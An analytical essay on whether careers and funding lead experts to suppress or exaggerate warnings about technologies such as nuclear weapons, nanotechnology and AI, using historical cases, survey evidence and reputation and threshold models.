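# How professional incentives affect expert warnings about transformative technologies

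## What it means for an expert warning to be suppressed

An expert warning is a public statement, by someone with relevant expertise, that a technology may do serious harm or may arrive sooner than others expect. Most people able to give such a warning work in the field they would be warning about, where colleagues review their papers, award their grants and decide on their promotions. Some observers think this dependence silences experts, some think it rewards alarm, and some think it matters less than the ordinary caution of scientists who are not sure.

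Nuclear physics offers an early example of how hard it is for an outsider to tell whether experts are holding back a warning. In March 1939 physicists at Columbia University in New York found that uranium atoms release neutrons when they split, which meant that a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, might be possible. Soon afterwards Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, cautiously explained this to a Navy committee in Washington. Nothing came of the meeting, according to his colleague Leo Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*. From Fermi's account, a committee member could have concluded that physicists were calm, unsure or keeping something back, and each conclusion would have been true of at least one physicist. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion. Fermi had put the chance of a chain reaction at 10% a few weeks earlier. Szilard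 went home from his own experiment thinking that "the world was headed for grief", according to *Leo Szilard*, a page from OSTI, the US energy department's science information office. He was pressing his colleagues to keep the result out of print.

Three years later, in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov correctly took a similar silence as a sign of secrecy. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) recounts how he looked through the journals, noticed that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years, and wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union needed its own bomb programme. Flyorov had an advantage over the Navy committee because he knew how much physicists had been publishing before they stopped.

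### Warnings, timelines and transformative technologies

People who study disasters have no agreed definition of "warning", and Anticipation Hub's *Warnings as Social Processes* raises the possibility that none is needed. For experts and their careers, though, it matters a good deal whether a warning is public. Hundreds of prominent people signed a 2023 statement, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The experts who signed it were giving a public warning. Field, Douglas and Krueger spoke to 25 AI researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers spoke anonymously, so no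 employer or colleague could hold their answers against them. The private–public gap is the difference between what experts say when nobody can trace it to them and what they say under their own names.

A timeline is an estimate of when a technology will reach a stated capability. A short timeline can be a sales pitch, or it can be a warning if the speaker means that society has less time to prepare than it thinks.

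"Transformative" has a stronger and a weaker sense. Open Philanthropy defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution (Muehlhauser, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*). *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) uses a weaker sense, centred on practically irreversible change, which no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. Electricity qualifies because it is used throughout the economy. Nuclear weapons have few uses, but they qualify because they permanently altered how great powers deal with each other. The weaker sense is more useful for thinking about warnings, since a technology can warrant a warning without remaking civilisation.

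### Five causes of silence

An employer can suppress a warning just by asking the expert to keep quiet. In 1940 Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which made it a suitable material for a nuclear reactor. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, and Fermi lost his temper. Then George Pegram, who ran the physics department, made the same request, and Fermi complied. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) suggests that this secrecy could conceivably have affected the course of the war, because German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly and gave up on it. Fermi withheld a measurement rather than a warning, but an employer can suppress either in the same way. Companies can also suppress warnings by contract, for example with a non-disparagement clause, which forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company.

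Self-censorship means withholding a view for fear of the consequences of stating it, even if nobody has asked for silence. In early 2025 the press reported that US science agencies were screening documents for a list of flagged words, among them "women", "equity" and "climate crisis". Nobody automatically lost a grant for using one. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat*, compared economists at universities that rely heavily on federal research money with economists at universities that rely on it less. The probability that a paper used a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points in the first group relative to the second. The drop also appeared among papers that acknowledged no federal funding, where the government had no direct leverage. About half of the drop came from papers whose main research question concerned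 those subjects, so it probably reflects more than a change of vocabulary. The result depends somewhat on how economists are classified. When Rohner and colleagues classified each economist only by his or her own university, the effect shrank to 1.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Fermi's manner with the Navy looks more like a professional norm of restraint. Szilard had first raised the idea of a dangerous chain reaction with him through Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, and Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, and when Rabi asked what "remote" meant, he said 10%. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". Fermi gave the number as soon as he was asked, so he wasn't hiding anything. He thought a careful scientist plays down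 what nobody has yet shown. The climate scientist James Hansen introduced the phrase "scientific reticence" in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007). The phrase is broader than this norm and covers any reluctance to state alarming conclusions publicly, whatever its cause.

Other experts are quiet because they sincerely doubt there is much to warn about. Bohr was one, and Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which was racing the Columbia group, also believed that an atomic bomb was many years off, if it ever came. Weart judges that they were entirely correct about the kind of bomb people then had in mind, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. They had not thought of using the rare isotope uranium-235, or plutonium, which nobody had discovered. Their doubt was honest and well reasoned, but atomic bombs were built within six years.

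Selection effects are patterns that come from who enters, stays in or leaves a group, with nobody changing what they say. The size of the effect can be startling. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Their median answer before the event fell between 40% and 60%. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The wording differed a little and more than two years had passed, but much of the gap probably comes down to who chooses to spend an evening on the subject. A laboratory can go quiet by the same mechanism. If the people most worried about a technology turn down jobs building it, or resign, those who remain can speak with complete candour and still sound calm. Selection can also make a laboratory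 sound more excited than the rest of its field. Field and colleagues found academics more sceptical of explosive AI progress than researchers at the leading companies, and this could be because company researchers see more or because believers take company jobs. (Their own sample has the same problem, as only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to talk.)

It makes sense to call a warning suppressed when an expert believes the danger is real and would say so publicly if there were no penalty, but stays silent. Orders and self-censorship can both cause this, but sincere doubt cannot. Restraint is harder to classify. A scientist may hold back from habit without feeling any pressure, yet the habit may survive because reviewers and colleagues penalise people who lack it. With selection, the people who would have warned are not in the field, so no individual is holding anything back. Outsiders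 still do not hear from them, and an anonymous survey of the field would miss them too.

### What experts believe about each other

An expert deciding whether to speak usually has some idea of how many colleagues agree. This estimate of what peers believe is a second-order belief, and such beliefs are often wrong.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many members of a group privately hold a view but each wrongly thinks that few others do. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research, includes a classic case from 1931. Most white members of college fraternities said privately that they had no objection to admitting racial minorities, but they consistently voted to keep them out, believing that most other members objected. A more familiar case is a lecture that nobody understands, where each student sees no raised hands, concludes that everyone else has followed, and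 doesn't raise his own. Researchers who are worried about a technology could similarly each assume, wrongly, that few of their colleagues share the concern.

The false-consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's own view. It is a different kind of error from pluralistic ignorance, and the two can occur together even though they sound like opposites. Pluralistic ignorance is a gap between what a group believes and what its members, on average, think it believes, while false consensus is a correlation, across individuals, between a person's own view and their guess about the views of others.

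Suppose six out of ten researchers are worried about a technology. If all ten guess that only three are worried, the group shows pluralistic ignorance. If the worried researchers guess eight and the others guess three, the average guess is correct at six, and the group shows only false consensus. If the worried researchers guess four and the others guess two, the group shows both.

Climate scientists show something close to this last pattern, though mildly. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (Wynes, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 211 Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) report authors, who gave their own forecasts and guessed their peers' forecasts. The two were correlated at 0.55 to 0.78, which is strong false consensus. For peak warming by 2100, the median was 2.7 °C for both respondents' own forecasts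 and their guesses about peers, so there was almost no collective error. For the year in which the world stops adding carbon dioxide to the air, the median was 2075 for their own forecasts and 2070 for their guesses, so they thought their peers were slightly more hopeful than they were themselves. Wynes and colleagues suggest that this could be weak evidence of a bias against sharing alarming predictions, and "weak" seems right for a difference of five years.

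False consensus may lead an expert to speak for "the scientific community" with more confidence than the community would support, while pluralistic ignorance makes an expert more likely to say nothing.

Preference falsification goes further than silence. The economist Timur Kuran defines it as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference", in a passage quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*. A researcher who fears a technology but signs a letter calling such fears overblown is falsifying their preference, and so is one who feels no fear but professes it to please a funder. In both cases, colleagues who see the statement will take it as evidence of what their peers think and become more mistaken about their peers' views.

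### False alarms and missed warnings

Anyone who gives warnings can raise a false alarm, by warning of a harm that does not come, or miss a warning, by failing to warn of one that does. Szilard saw his disagreement with Fermi in roughly these terms. He recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

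Simple arithmetic helps explain Rabi's reaction to the 10%. Let p be the probability of the harm, M how bad a missed warning would be, and F how bad a false alarm would be, and suppose that a timely warning would avert the harm. Then warning is worthwhile whenever p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. At a probability of 10%, it is worthwhile if missing the harm would be more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. A bomb in Hitler's hands would easily meet that condition. But the scientist who gives the warning bears much of F personally, through damage to their reputation, while M falls on everybody.

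False alarms also harm the public. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note on disaster warnings, cites research showing that people who have lived through several false alarms sometimes treat the next warning as harmless. The public can also mistake a near miss for a false alarm. Similarly, when people act on a warning and prevent the harm, the person who gave it appears to have been wrong.

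### The pressures, and three views of what they do

Six pressures come up repeatedly: grants, promotion, standing among peers, access to laboratories and officials, equity, and fear of regulation. The physicists of 1939 and 1940 felt the first four, although they were mostly deciding whether to withhold results. Joliot's team refused to delay publication partly because it might have trouble raising money for nuclear power if others published first. Szilard told a government committee that a young, unknown physicist makes a real sacrifice by not publishing, and proposed extra pay as compensation. Rabi advised Szilard to give way on secrecy because he was the only one in the Columbia group who wanted it, and holding out would make his position there difficult and eventually impossible. Szilard had no post at Columbia, only permission to experiment there for three months. Even Fermi, a Nobel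 laureate, could not count on officials to listen to him. After his briefing, a Navy adviser telephoned another physicist to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist.

Equity matters more now that companies do much of the research. Staff who own shares may lose money if a warning frightens off customers or investors. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that AI labs need to raise another $20 billion every year, and that managing investors' expectations is the key to doing so. Experts who fear regulation expect a warning to bring in rules that slow down their own work, including the harmless parts.

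Most of these pressures can either suppress warnings or encourage them. A foundation that funds research on a danger gives its grantees a reason to keep finding one, and a company's shares may rise on news that its product is frighteningly powerful. Accusations of suppression and of exaggeration are both common in arguments about AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts such arguments by theme, and one theme, which six speakers raised, includes the charge that researchers and institutions censor themselves or deny the risks because the risks unsettle them. Another speaker attributed talk of extinction to male status anxiety. Neither charge comes with much evidence about anyone's motives.

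Experts may express less alarm in public than they feel in private because warnings could hurt their careers and funding, or more because frightening claims attract money and attention. They may also mostly say what they think, and sound cautious because they are uncertain.

The histories of three fields help answer this question. In the 1970s, molecular biologists who had just learned to join DNA from different species warned the public about their own experiments, and within a decade many of them had backed away from the warning. Climate scientists mostly study a harm rather than build the technology that causes it, so governments often have power over their careers, and those governments may or may not welcome their findings. AI researchers have alternated between bold promises and embarrassed caution since 1956, and many of them now work for the companies that sell the technology.

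## The view that careers and funding silence experts

According to this view, even honest, well-informed experts who want to protect the public can have good reason to keep quiet, because a warning changes what listeners think of the person who gives it. Colleagues who wait for each other to speak add to the pressure, and so do funders who may dislike what they hear. The view doesn't assume that experts are cowards or that anyone secretly orders them to stay silent.

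### An honest adviser who hides a danger

The economist Stephen Morris showed in *Political Correctness* (2001) how an adviser with no selfish motive can end up hiding what she knows. His example is a social scientist who advises a policymaker on affirmative action. She isn't racist, but she has concluded that the policy is a bad way to tackle racism. Racists oppose the policy too, so if she advises against it, the policymaker will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She wants that later advice to count, so she recommends the policy. The policymaker can work this out, so he learns nothing from her recommendation, and he would learn nothing from it even if she sincerely favoured the policy.

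The argument carries over to technological risk if alarmists take the place of racists. Suppose one adviser in five is an alarmist who always says "danger", danger is real one time in ten, and the other advisers are honest and know the truth. Honest advisers then say "danger" only one time in ten. The probability that someone who says it is an alarmist is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.71

Before the adviser spoke, listeners thought there was a 20% chance that she was an alarmist. Her truthful warning raised that to 71%. If she had said "safe", it would have dropped to zero, because alarmists never say that.

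If events confirm the danger, the figure falls back to 20%, where it started. Every adviser, honest or alarmist, would have said "danger" in that case, so listeners can no longer tell from the statement which kind she is. If honest advisers are mistaken one time in ten, confirmation brings the figure down only to about 22%, so she is slightly worse off than before she spoke, even though she was right. Morris proves more generally that when advisers' information is imperfect and listeners suspect a bias in one direction, any statement that a biased adviser would favour lowers the speaker's reputation, whether or not it turns out to be true.

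The delay before a warning is confirmed makes a large difference. An adviser with twenty years left in her career who warns of a harm two years away spends two years at 71% and eighteen at 20%, an average of about 25%. If the harm is forty years away, she spends all twenty years at 71%, or higher if colleagues count each year without the harm against her. An adviser who knew of that danger but said the technology was safe would retire before anyone found out.

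Fear of exposure can keep advisers honest. Morris found that advisers who know the truth may all tell it if they care enough about later decisions and if listeners treat anyone whose statement proves false as biased. The same is true of advisers who can prove afterwards what their evidence was. So the 71% does not by itself guarantee silence. The model gives most reason to expect silence when the evidence is a matter of expert judgement and the harm is too distant to expose anyone, as with many warnings about new technologies.

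Morris's result partly favours the other side, because he shows that silence is certain only when the present decision matters little compared with the later ones on which the adviser hopes to be heard. A scientist who thinks a technology might kill millions of people is hardly in that position. One could reply that a single scientist's warning seldom settles a decision, so she is weighing a certain loss of reputation against a small chance of changing the outcome. The reply is plausible, but it fits poorly with Morris's starting assumption that the adviser's word decides policy.

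The effect also depends on which bias listeners suspect. By the same reasoning, listeners who mainly worry that industry is paying an adviser will penalise reassurance. If they suspect some advisers of alarmism and others of salesmanship, an honest adviser who can say only "danger" or "safe" has no reason to lie. But when advisers can give more graded answers, Morris expects their statements to cluster in the middle. AI researchers face both suspicions, so they may make bland statements rather than stay silent.

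### Waiting for someone else to speak

Experts risk less by giving a warning when others have already given it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a model on this idea in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), with riots as his main example. In the model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before they will. The number of people who act at each step is the number whose thresholds were met by the previous step.

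Ten researchers might all be privately worried about a technology but differ in how many others must speak before they will. The first will speak even if nobody else has, the second needs one other person to have spoken, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first speaks, which leads the second to speak, and eventually all ten have warned the public. If the second researcher needed two others instead of one, only the first would speak, even though the average number required would have risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

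An outsider who counted the warnings would conclude that most of the field was alarmed in the first case and that only one eccentric was in the second. Granovetter concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Pluralistic ignorance adds to the problem, because researchers who hear only one colleague give a warning will assume that the other eight disagree with it.

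Kuran applied similar reasoning to the fall of communism in *Now out of Never* (1991). By hiding their dislike of their governments, East Europeans misled each other about the chances of a successful uprising. The governments looked invincible until enough people lost their fear, and then open opposition could grow very rapidly. If experts behave the same way, a field could go from near silence to a great many warnings with little change in what its members privately believe, so a sudden surge in warnings would be poor evidence that they had discovered something new.

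The ten-researcher example probably exaggerates how fragile these cascades are. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people occasionally speak slightly before their threshold is reached, or stay silent after it is. With this small amount of randomness, a single missing threshold mattered much less, because somebody was likely to fill the gap by chance. Randomness could even start a cascade in a group with too few people willing to go first, and its effects were stronger in larger groups. But the model also lets people change their minds and drop out, which is easier for a rioter than for a scientist who has signed an open letter. Macy and Evtushenko still agree with Granovetter that a group can get stuck in behaviour that does not match its members' preferences.

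The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a related theory, the spiral of silence, in 1974. It holds that people who sense their opinion is losing ground keep it to themselves for fear of isolation, which makes the opinion look weaker still and leads more people to fall silent. Researchers have tested the theory many times and found only small effects. Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan (1997) pooled surveys and found a correlation of about 0.05 between thinking that others share one's opinion and being willing to express it. Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski (2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10, which means that perceived support accounts for about 1% of the variation in willingness to speak.

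This is a serious problem for the view that social discomfort alone keeps experts quiet, though most of the participants were members of the public with little to lose. Many studies ask people whether they would discuss a topic with a stranger, who would have no say over their funding. Matthes and colleagues found a stronger relationship when people were talking to family, friends or neighbours, whose good opinion presumably matters more to them. Colleagues may be more like neighbours than strangers, but the studies do not test that directly.

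### Forecasters who prefer to be wrong together

Experts also worry about looking incompetent, which can distort timelines in particular. The economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein (1990) found that managers who want a reputation for good judgement will sometimes, in Morris's summary, "say the expected thing" even when their own information suggests otherwise. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, skilled managers tend to see the same evidence while unskilled ones see only noise, so agreement looks like a sign of skill. A manager who errs along with everyone else can also blame bad luck. John Maynard Keynes had already written in 1936 that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

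The incentive can exist even when there is no one to copy. Suppose that half of all forecasters are skilled and right 90% of the time, that the other half are right 50% of the time, and that nobody, including the forecasters, knows who is skilled. Danger is again real 10% of the time. If a forecaster studies the evidence and it points to danger, the chance that the danger is real rises from 10% to about 21%, because forecasters are right 70% of the time on average.

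He now has to say "danger" or "safe" in public. If he proves right, listeners will think there is a 64% chance that he is skilled, and if he proves wrong, a 17% chance. Since the danger probably won't materialise, he can expect that figure to average about 26% if he says "danger" and 54% if he says "safe". He says "safe", which is correct in the sense that safety is still the likelier outcome, but nobody else knows that the risk has doubled.

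Letting an expert state a percentage would help him convey what he knows, but not completely. In *Professional Advice*, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analyse experts who want to seem well informed and find that they generally cannot convey everything they know. If listeners took such an expert's words at face value, he would do better to shade his advice towards what they already expected.

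Herding would discourage warnings in a field where most experts expect things to go well, but reassurance in one where most expect disaster. It can affect forecasts of timing in either kind of field, since a forecaster who names a date far from everyone else's will look foolish for years before anyone can check it. Climate researchers have described a tendency in their own field to err on the side of least drama, which could have reputational causes of this kind or quite different ones.

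### What researchers do when their funding is at risk

The models above show that silence can be rational, but not how common it is. Rohner and colleagues found that economists avoided flagged words after a change of government, and in an older study, researchers reported what they had done under similar pressure.

In July 2003 the US congressman Patrick Toomey proposed cancelling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Four of the five paid for studies of sexual behaviour. The proposal failed by two votes. That October a congressional staffer accidentally sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants, held by 157 researchers. Most of the grants paid for work on sexual behaviour, drug use and other matters related to HIV. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had compiled the list. The NIH reviewed all the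 grants and defended every one, and no researcher lost funding.

For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), the sociologist Joanna Kempner interviewed 30 of these researchers two to three years later, then sent a survey to all 162 people whose grants had come under attack. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said they now removed "red flag" words, such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange", from the titles and abstracts of their applications. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". NIH officials often recommended such changes. About a quarter went further, with 7% reframing their studies to make them less politically sensitive and 17% dropping studies or choosing not to renew them. Four people changed jobs because of the controversy, one of whom left academic research.

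More than half of the respondents thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only about a third thought their own chances had fallen. Kempner's explanation is that they expected self-censorship to protect them. Nearly half felt at least some pride at being on the list, and several called it a badge of honour, but Kempner found that even defiant respondents censored themselves.

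Her study cannot establish that the controversy caused these changes, because it has no comparison group and relies on people's memories and their own accounts of their motives. Only half of those she contacted replied, and this could bias the results in either direction, since three people refused to take part for fear of a subpoena while eight were keen to tell their story. The researchers were also changing what they studied and how they described it, which is quite different from withholding a public warning. Still, nobody can give a well-founded warning about a hazard that nobody has studied, and 17% is a large share of researchers to abandon work over a threat when nobody lost a grant because of it.

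### What sponsors get for their money

Money can also affect research without any threat. The funding effect is a measured link between who pays for research and its conclusions, and the best evidence for it comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covered 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 out of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. The conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their results, so some of the bias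 may enter when researchers write up what they found.

Findings about harms are more relevant to warnings, but the evidence on them is much weaker. Only four papers contributed, giving a ratio of 1.37 for results favourable to the sponsor. The interval, from 0.64 to 2.93, is compatible with a large effect, no effect or the opposite effect.

A second review, Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines* (2020), covers expert advice in guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and review articles. Documents whose authors had financial conflicts of interest were 1.26 times as likely to recommend the drug or device in question (confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). The ratio for opinion pieces, which most resemble a public statement by an expert, was 2.62, but with a confidence interval of 0.91 to 7.55. In 15 of the 21 studies, the documents compared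 may also have differed in other ways, such as which drugs they covered.

In AI, researchers have mostly counted ties to industry rather than measured their effects. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, searched for the funding sources of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Among the 149 whose funding they could determine, 52% had received money directly from a large technology company. When they also counted funding during graduate study and past employment, the share with some financial tie rose to 84%. Among 33 professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 32 had such a tie. These percentages exclude the many professors whose funding they could not determine, and including them lowers the 52% to 29%. The share with direct funding was 58% both for the professors who had published on ethics and for AI researchers in general, so the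 companies don't seem to have singled out ethicists for direct funding.

Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, which set up a council in the 1950s to fund research on smoking and health. Lawyers usually controlled the council's money, and they turned down proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. They preferred basic research on cancer, or work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. The industry could therefore shape the research by choosing whom to pay. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they cannot prove that technology companies intend to shape research in this way. The tobacco industry's plans became public only through lawsuits.

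Social media research offers some evidence of a similar pattern. According to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), half of the papers on social media in top journals have ties to industry through funding, collaboration or employment, and the authors mostly do not disclose them. Papers with such ties tend to pay less attention to the effects of platform-wide features, which are presumably what regulators would most want to know about. It isn't clear whether companies steer their academic partners towards safer questions or pick partners who were already asking them.

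Companies also have leverage because they hold the data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that the firms that regulation might affect control much of the information scientists would need to justify it. A researcher who loses a company's goodwill may therefore lose the means of studying its products. Keeping that goodwill may also help a researcher gain an audience, since *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by big tech companies attract more citations, although the companies may just be good at finding researchers whose work is already influential.

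### The nanotechnology dispute

Nanotechnology is a closer parallel to warnings about transformative technologies than drug trials or grant applications, because a prominent advocate accused the field of denying a risk to protect its funding. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a book about molecular machines, called assemblers, that would build objects atom by atom. He warned that self-copying assemblers might run out of control and destroy the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". By the early 2000s the US government was spending heavily on nanotechnology, but the word had come to cover almost any work on very small structures, most of it unrelated to assemblers. In a 2004 article, *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding*, Drexler accused leaders of the field of dismissing assemblers partly for fear that public alarm would interfere with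 their funding.

Drexler's main opponent was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule. Smalley had interests at stake, since he had urged Congress to fund nanotechnology and had co-founded a company that made carbon nanotubes. But he also had scientific objections, which he published in *Scientific American* in 2001 and pressed in an exchange with Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. He argued that an assembler would have to hold many atoms at once to control a chemical reaction, and that there would be no room for all the "fingers" this required, because the fingers would be made of atoms too. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers.

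Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes in cells already build molecules precisely. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler hoped to make, and that pushing molecules together is not enough to make them react as intended. He ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

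Two days after the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law that authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. The timing fits Drexler's accusation, but Smalley's interests and his understanding of chemistry both gave him reason to reject Drexler's claims, so his public statements cannot show which motivated him. To show that the field was suppressing a warning, Drexler would have needed evidence of chemists who privately believed in dangerous assemblers but publicly dismissed them, and Smalley gave no sign of being one. The scientific question was still open in 2006, when a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing would be able to do. By then Drexler himself had played down grey goo, arguing in a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming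 machines that copy themselves.

### Tenure and fame

If careers and funding silence experts, those with secure careers should speak more freely. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues to strike before joining than teachers with tenure would. In Morris's model, too, an adviser whom almost everybody trusts loses little by sounding like an alarmist. Suppose alarmists always say "danger" and other advisers say it 10% of the time. If listeners believe that one in a hundred advisers of her standing is an alarmist, hearing her say "danger" raises their estimate of the chance that she is one to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9%, compared with 71% if they believe that one in five is. Eminent scientists with permanent posts therefore risk little by warning the public, and if none of them does, sincere doubt becomes a more likely explanation for their silence.

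Tenure may protect researchers less than it seems to. Kempner found no clear difference in self-censorship between tenured and untenured researchers, although with only 82 respondents she could easily have missed one. A tenured professor keeps her salary but still needs grants to run a laboratory, and her students still need jobs. Company researchers have no tenure, and their employers can use contracts and dismissal against them.

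A famous scientist with nothing to lose may speak first and still not bring others along. If the most willing of the other nine researchers will speak only after two people have, no one else speaks, and outsiders may reasonably conclude that the rest of the field disagrees.

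## The view that careers and funding reward alarm

According to this view, the pressures on experts push mostly towards alarm, and their public warnings overstate what they privately believe. A scientist who announces that a technology is dangerous can expect press coverage, grants and invitations to advise governments, while one who announces that it is safe seldom makes the news and may be arguing for a smaller budget to study it.

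This view holds that careers and funding reward alarm, and that experts exaggerate because of those rewards. People who hold it often have good evidence that the rewards exist, but much less evidence about what experts privately believe.

### Climate scientists and the charge of alarmism

The physicist Fred Singer accused climate scientists of alarmism as early as 1989, and the climatologist Patrick Michaels later argued that they exaggerate to win publicity and research money. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues recount both accusations in *Climate change prediction* (2013) and reject the charge. The reasoning behind it is that governments fund research on problems they consider serious, so a scientist who found global warming to be trivial would undermine her own field's budget.

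Critics have often supported the charge with a remark that the climate scientist Stephen Schneider made to *Discover* magazine in 1989. In the shortened version, he said that scientists have to "offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and say little about their doubts. In the full passage, he first said that scientists have a duty to tell the whole truth, including every caveat, but are also human beings who want to prevent a disaster, which takes public support and therefore media coverage. He called the conflict a "double ethical bind" that no formula could resolve, and said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, which he hoped meant being both.

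In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further. In the newsletter of the American Physical Society, he attributed to Schneider a sentence Schneider had never said: "Scientists should consider stretching the truth." Simon admitted the error to the editor after the issue had gone to print. Schneider replied that he had been complaining about sound bites, because nobody gets enough airtime to cover either all the caveats or all the plausible threats. He recommended using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and writing articles and books where curious listeners could find the details.

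Schneider's explanation is convincing, but the full passage still describes a real pressure. He thought that the media reward drama and that a scientist who wants coverage has to supply some. This supports the claim that alarm is rewarded, but it does not show that he was less worried than he sounded. A person can leave out caveats because he believes in the danger and wants others to act on it.

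Brysse and colleagues answer the charge by arguing that climate scientists have, if anything, understated the threat in their peer-reviewed work. This is only a partial answer, because Schneider was talking about interviews, which are not peer-reviewed.

### How promises raise money

Sociologists have studied the financial value of bold claims for more than 20 years, in a field called the sociology of expectations. An article from 4S, a learned society for the social study of science, describes how collective excitement about an innovation draws in resources and new participants and creates pressure to act quickly.

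The process can happen without anyone lying. It might start when a laboratory says its machines will match human experts within five years. A funder cannot check this but does not want to miss out if it is true, so it funds the laboratory. Other funders notice and reason the same way, and their spending then looks like independent evidence that the promise is sound. The laboratory hires people, who then need the promise to keep its appeal.

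A warning can attract money in the same way, because anyone who says a technology will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous is also saying it will soon be powerful. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into threats. If a start-up claims its software can read customers' minds, a critic may warn of mind control without asking whether the software works. The warning brings the critic readers and gives the start-up free advertising. Vice admitted, in introducing a discussion of Vinsel's idea, that its own technology reporters were often fond of such doom-mongering, and listed AI, social media and biogenetics as typical subjects.

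Vinsel's criticism holds when the technology does not work as advertised. When it does work, the critic has identified a hazard, whether or not the manufacturer also boasts about the product. Also, not every threat helps to sell a technology. In the nanotechnology dispute, Drexler thought that leaders of the field dismissed the idea of dangerous assemblers because public alarm might cost them their funding, even though grand promises had helped them get it.

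There is no standard way to measure how much of a claim is hype. In *Critical Hype Studies*, a conference panel proposal, Galanos and Belsunces (2025) describe the study of hype as a growing field that still lacks a unified approach.

### Exaggerating power and exaggerating danger

An AI company will probably gain customers and investors by overstating what its product can do, but overstating the danger may drive them away or bring in regulators. Many statements overstate both. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027. The timeline is alarming, but the warning also attractively describes something Anthropic hopes to sell.

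How a warning affects sales also depends on who would suffer the harm. Customers can protect themselves from a company that admits its software sometimes deletes files by buying from a competitor, but switching gives them no protection if the company says that AI might kill everyone. A company may therefore lose fewer sales by talking about extinction than by honestly listing everyday faults, which makes such talk more suitable as advertising than it first appears.

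In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and restricted it to about 50 companies. The Decoder reported that some critics called the restriction a marketing ploy, while others suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers. Critics also compared the restriction to OpenAI's 2019 decision that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release.

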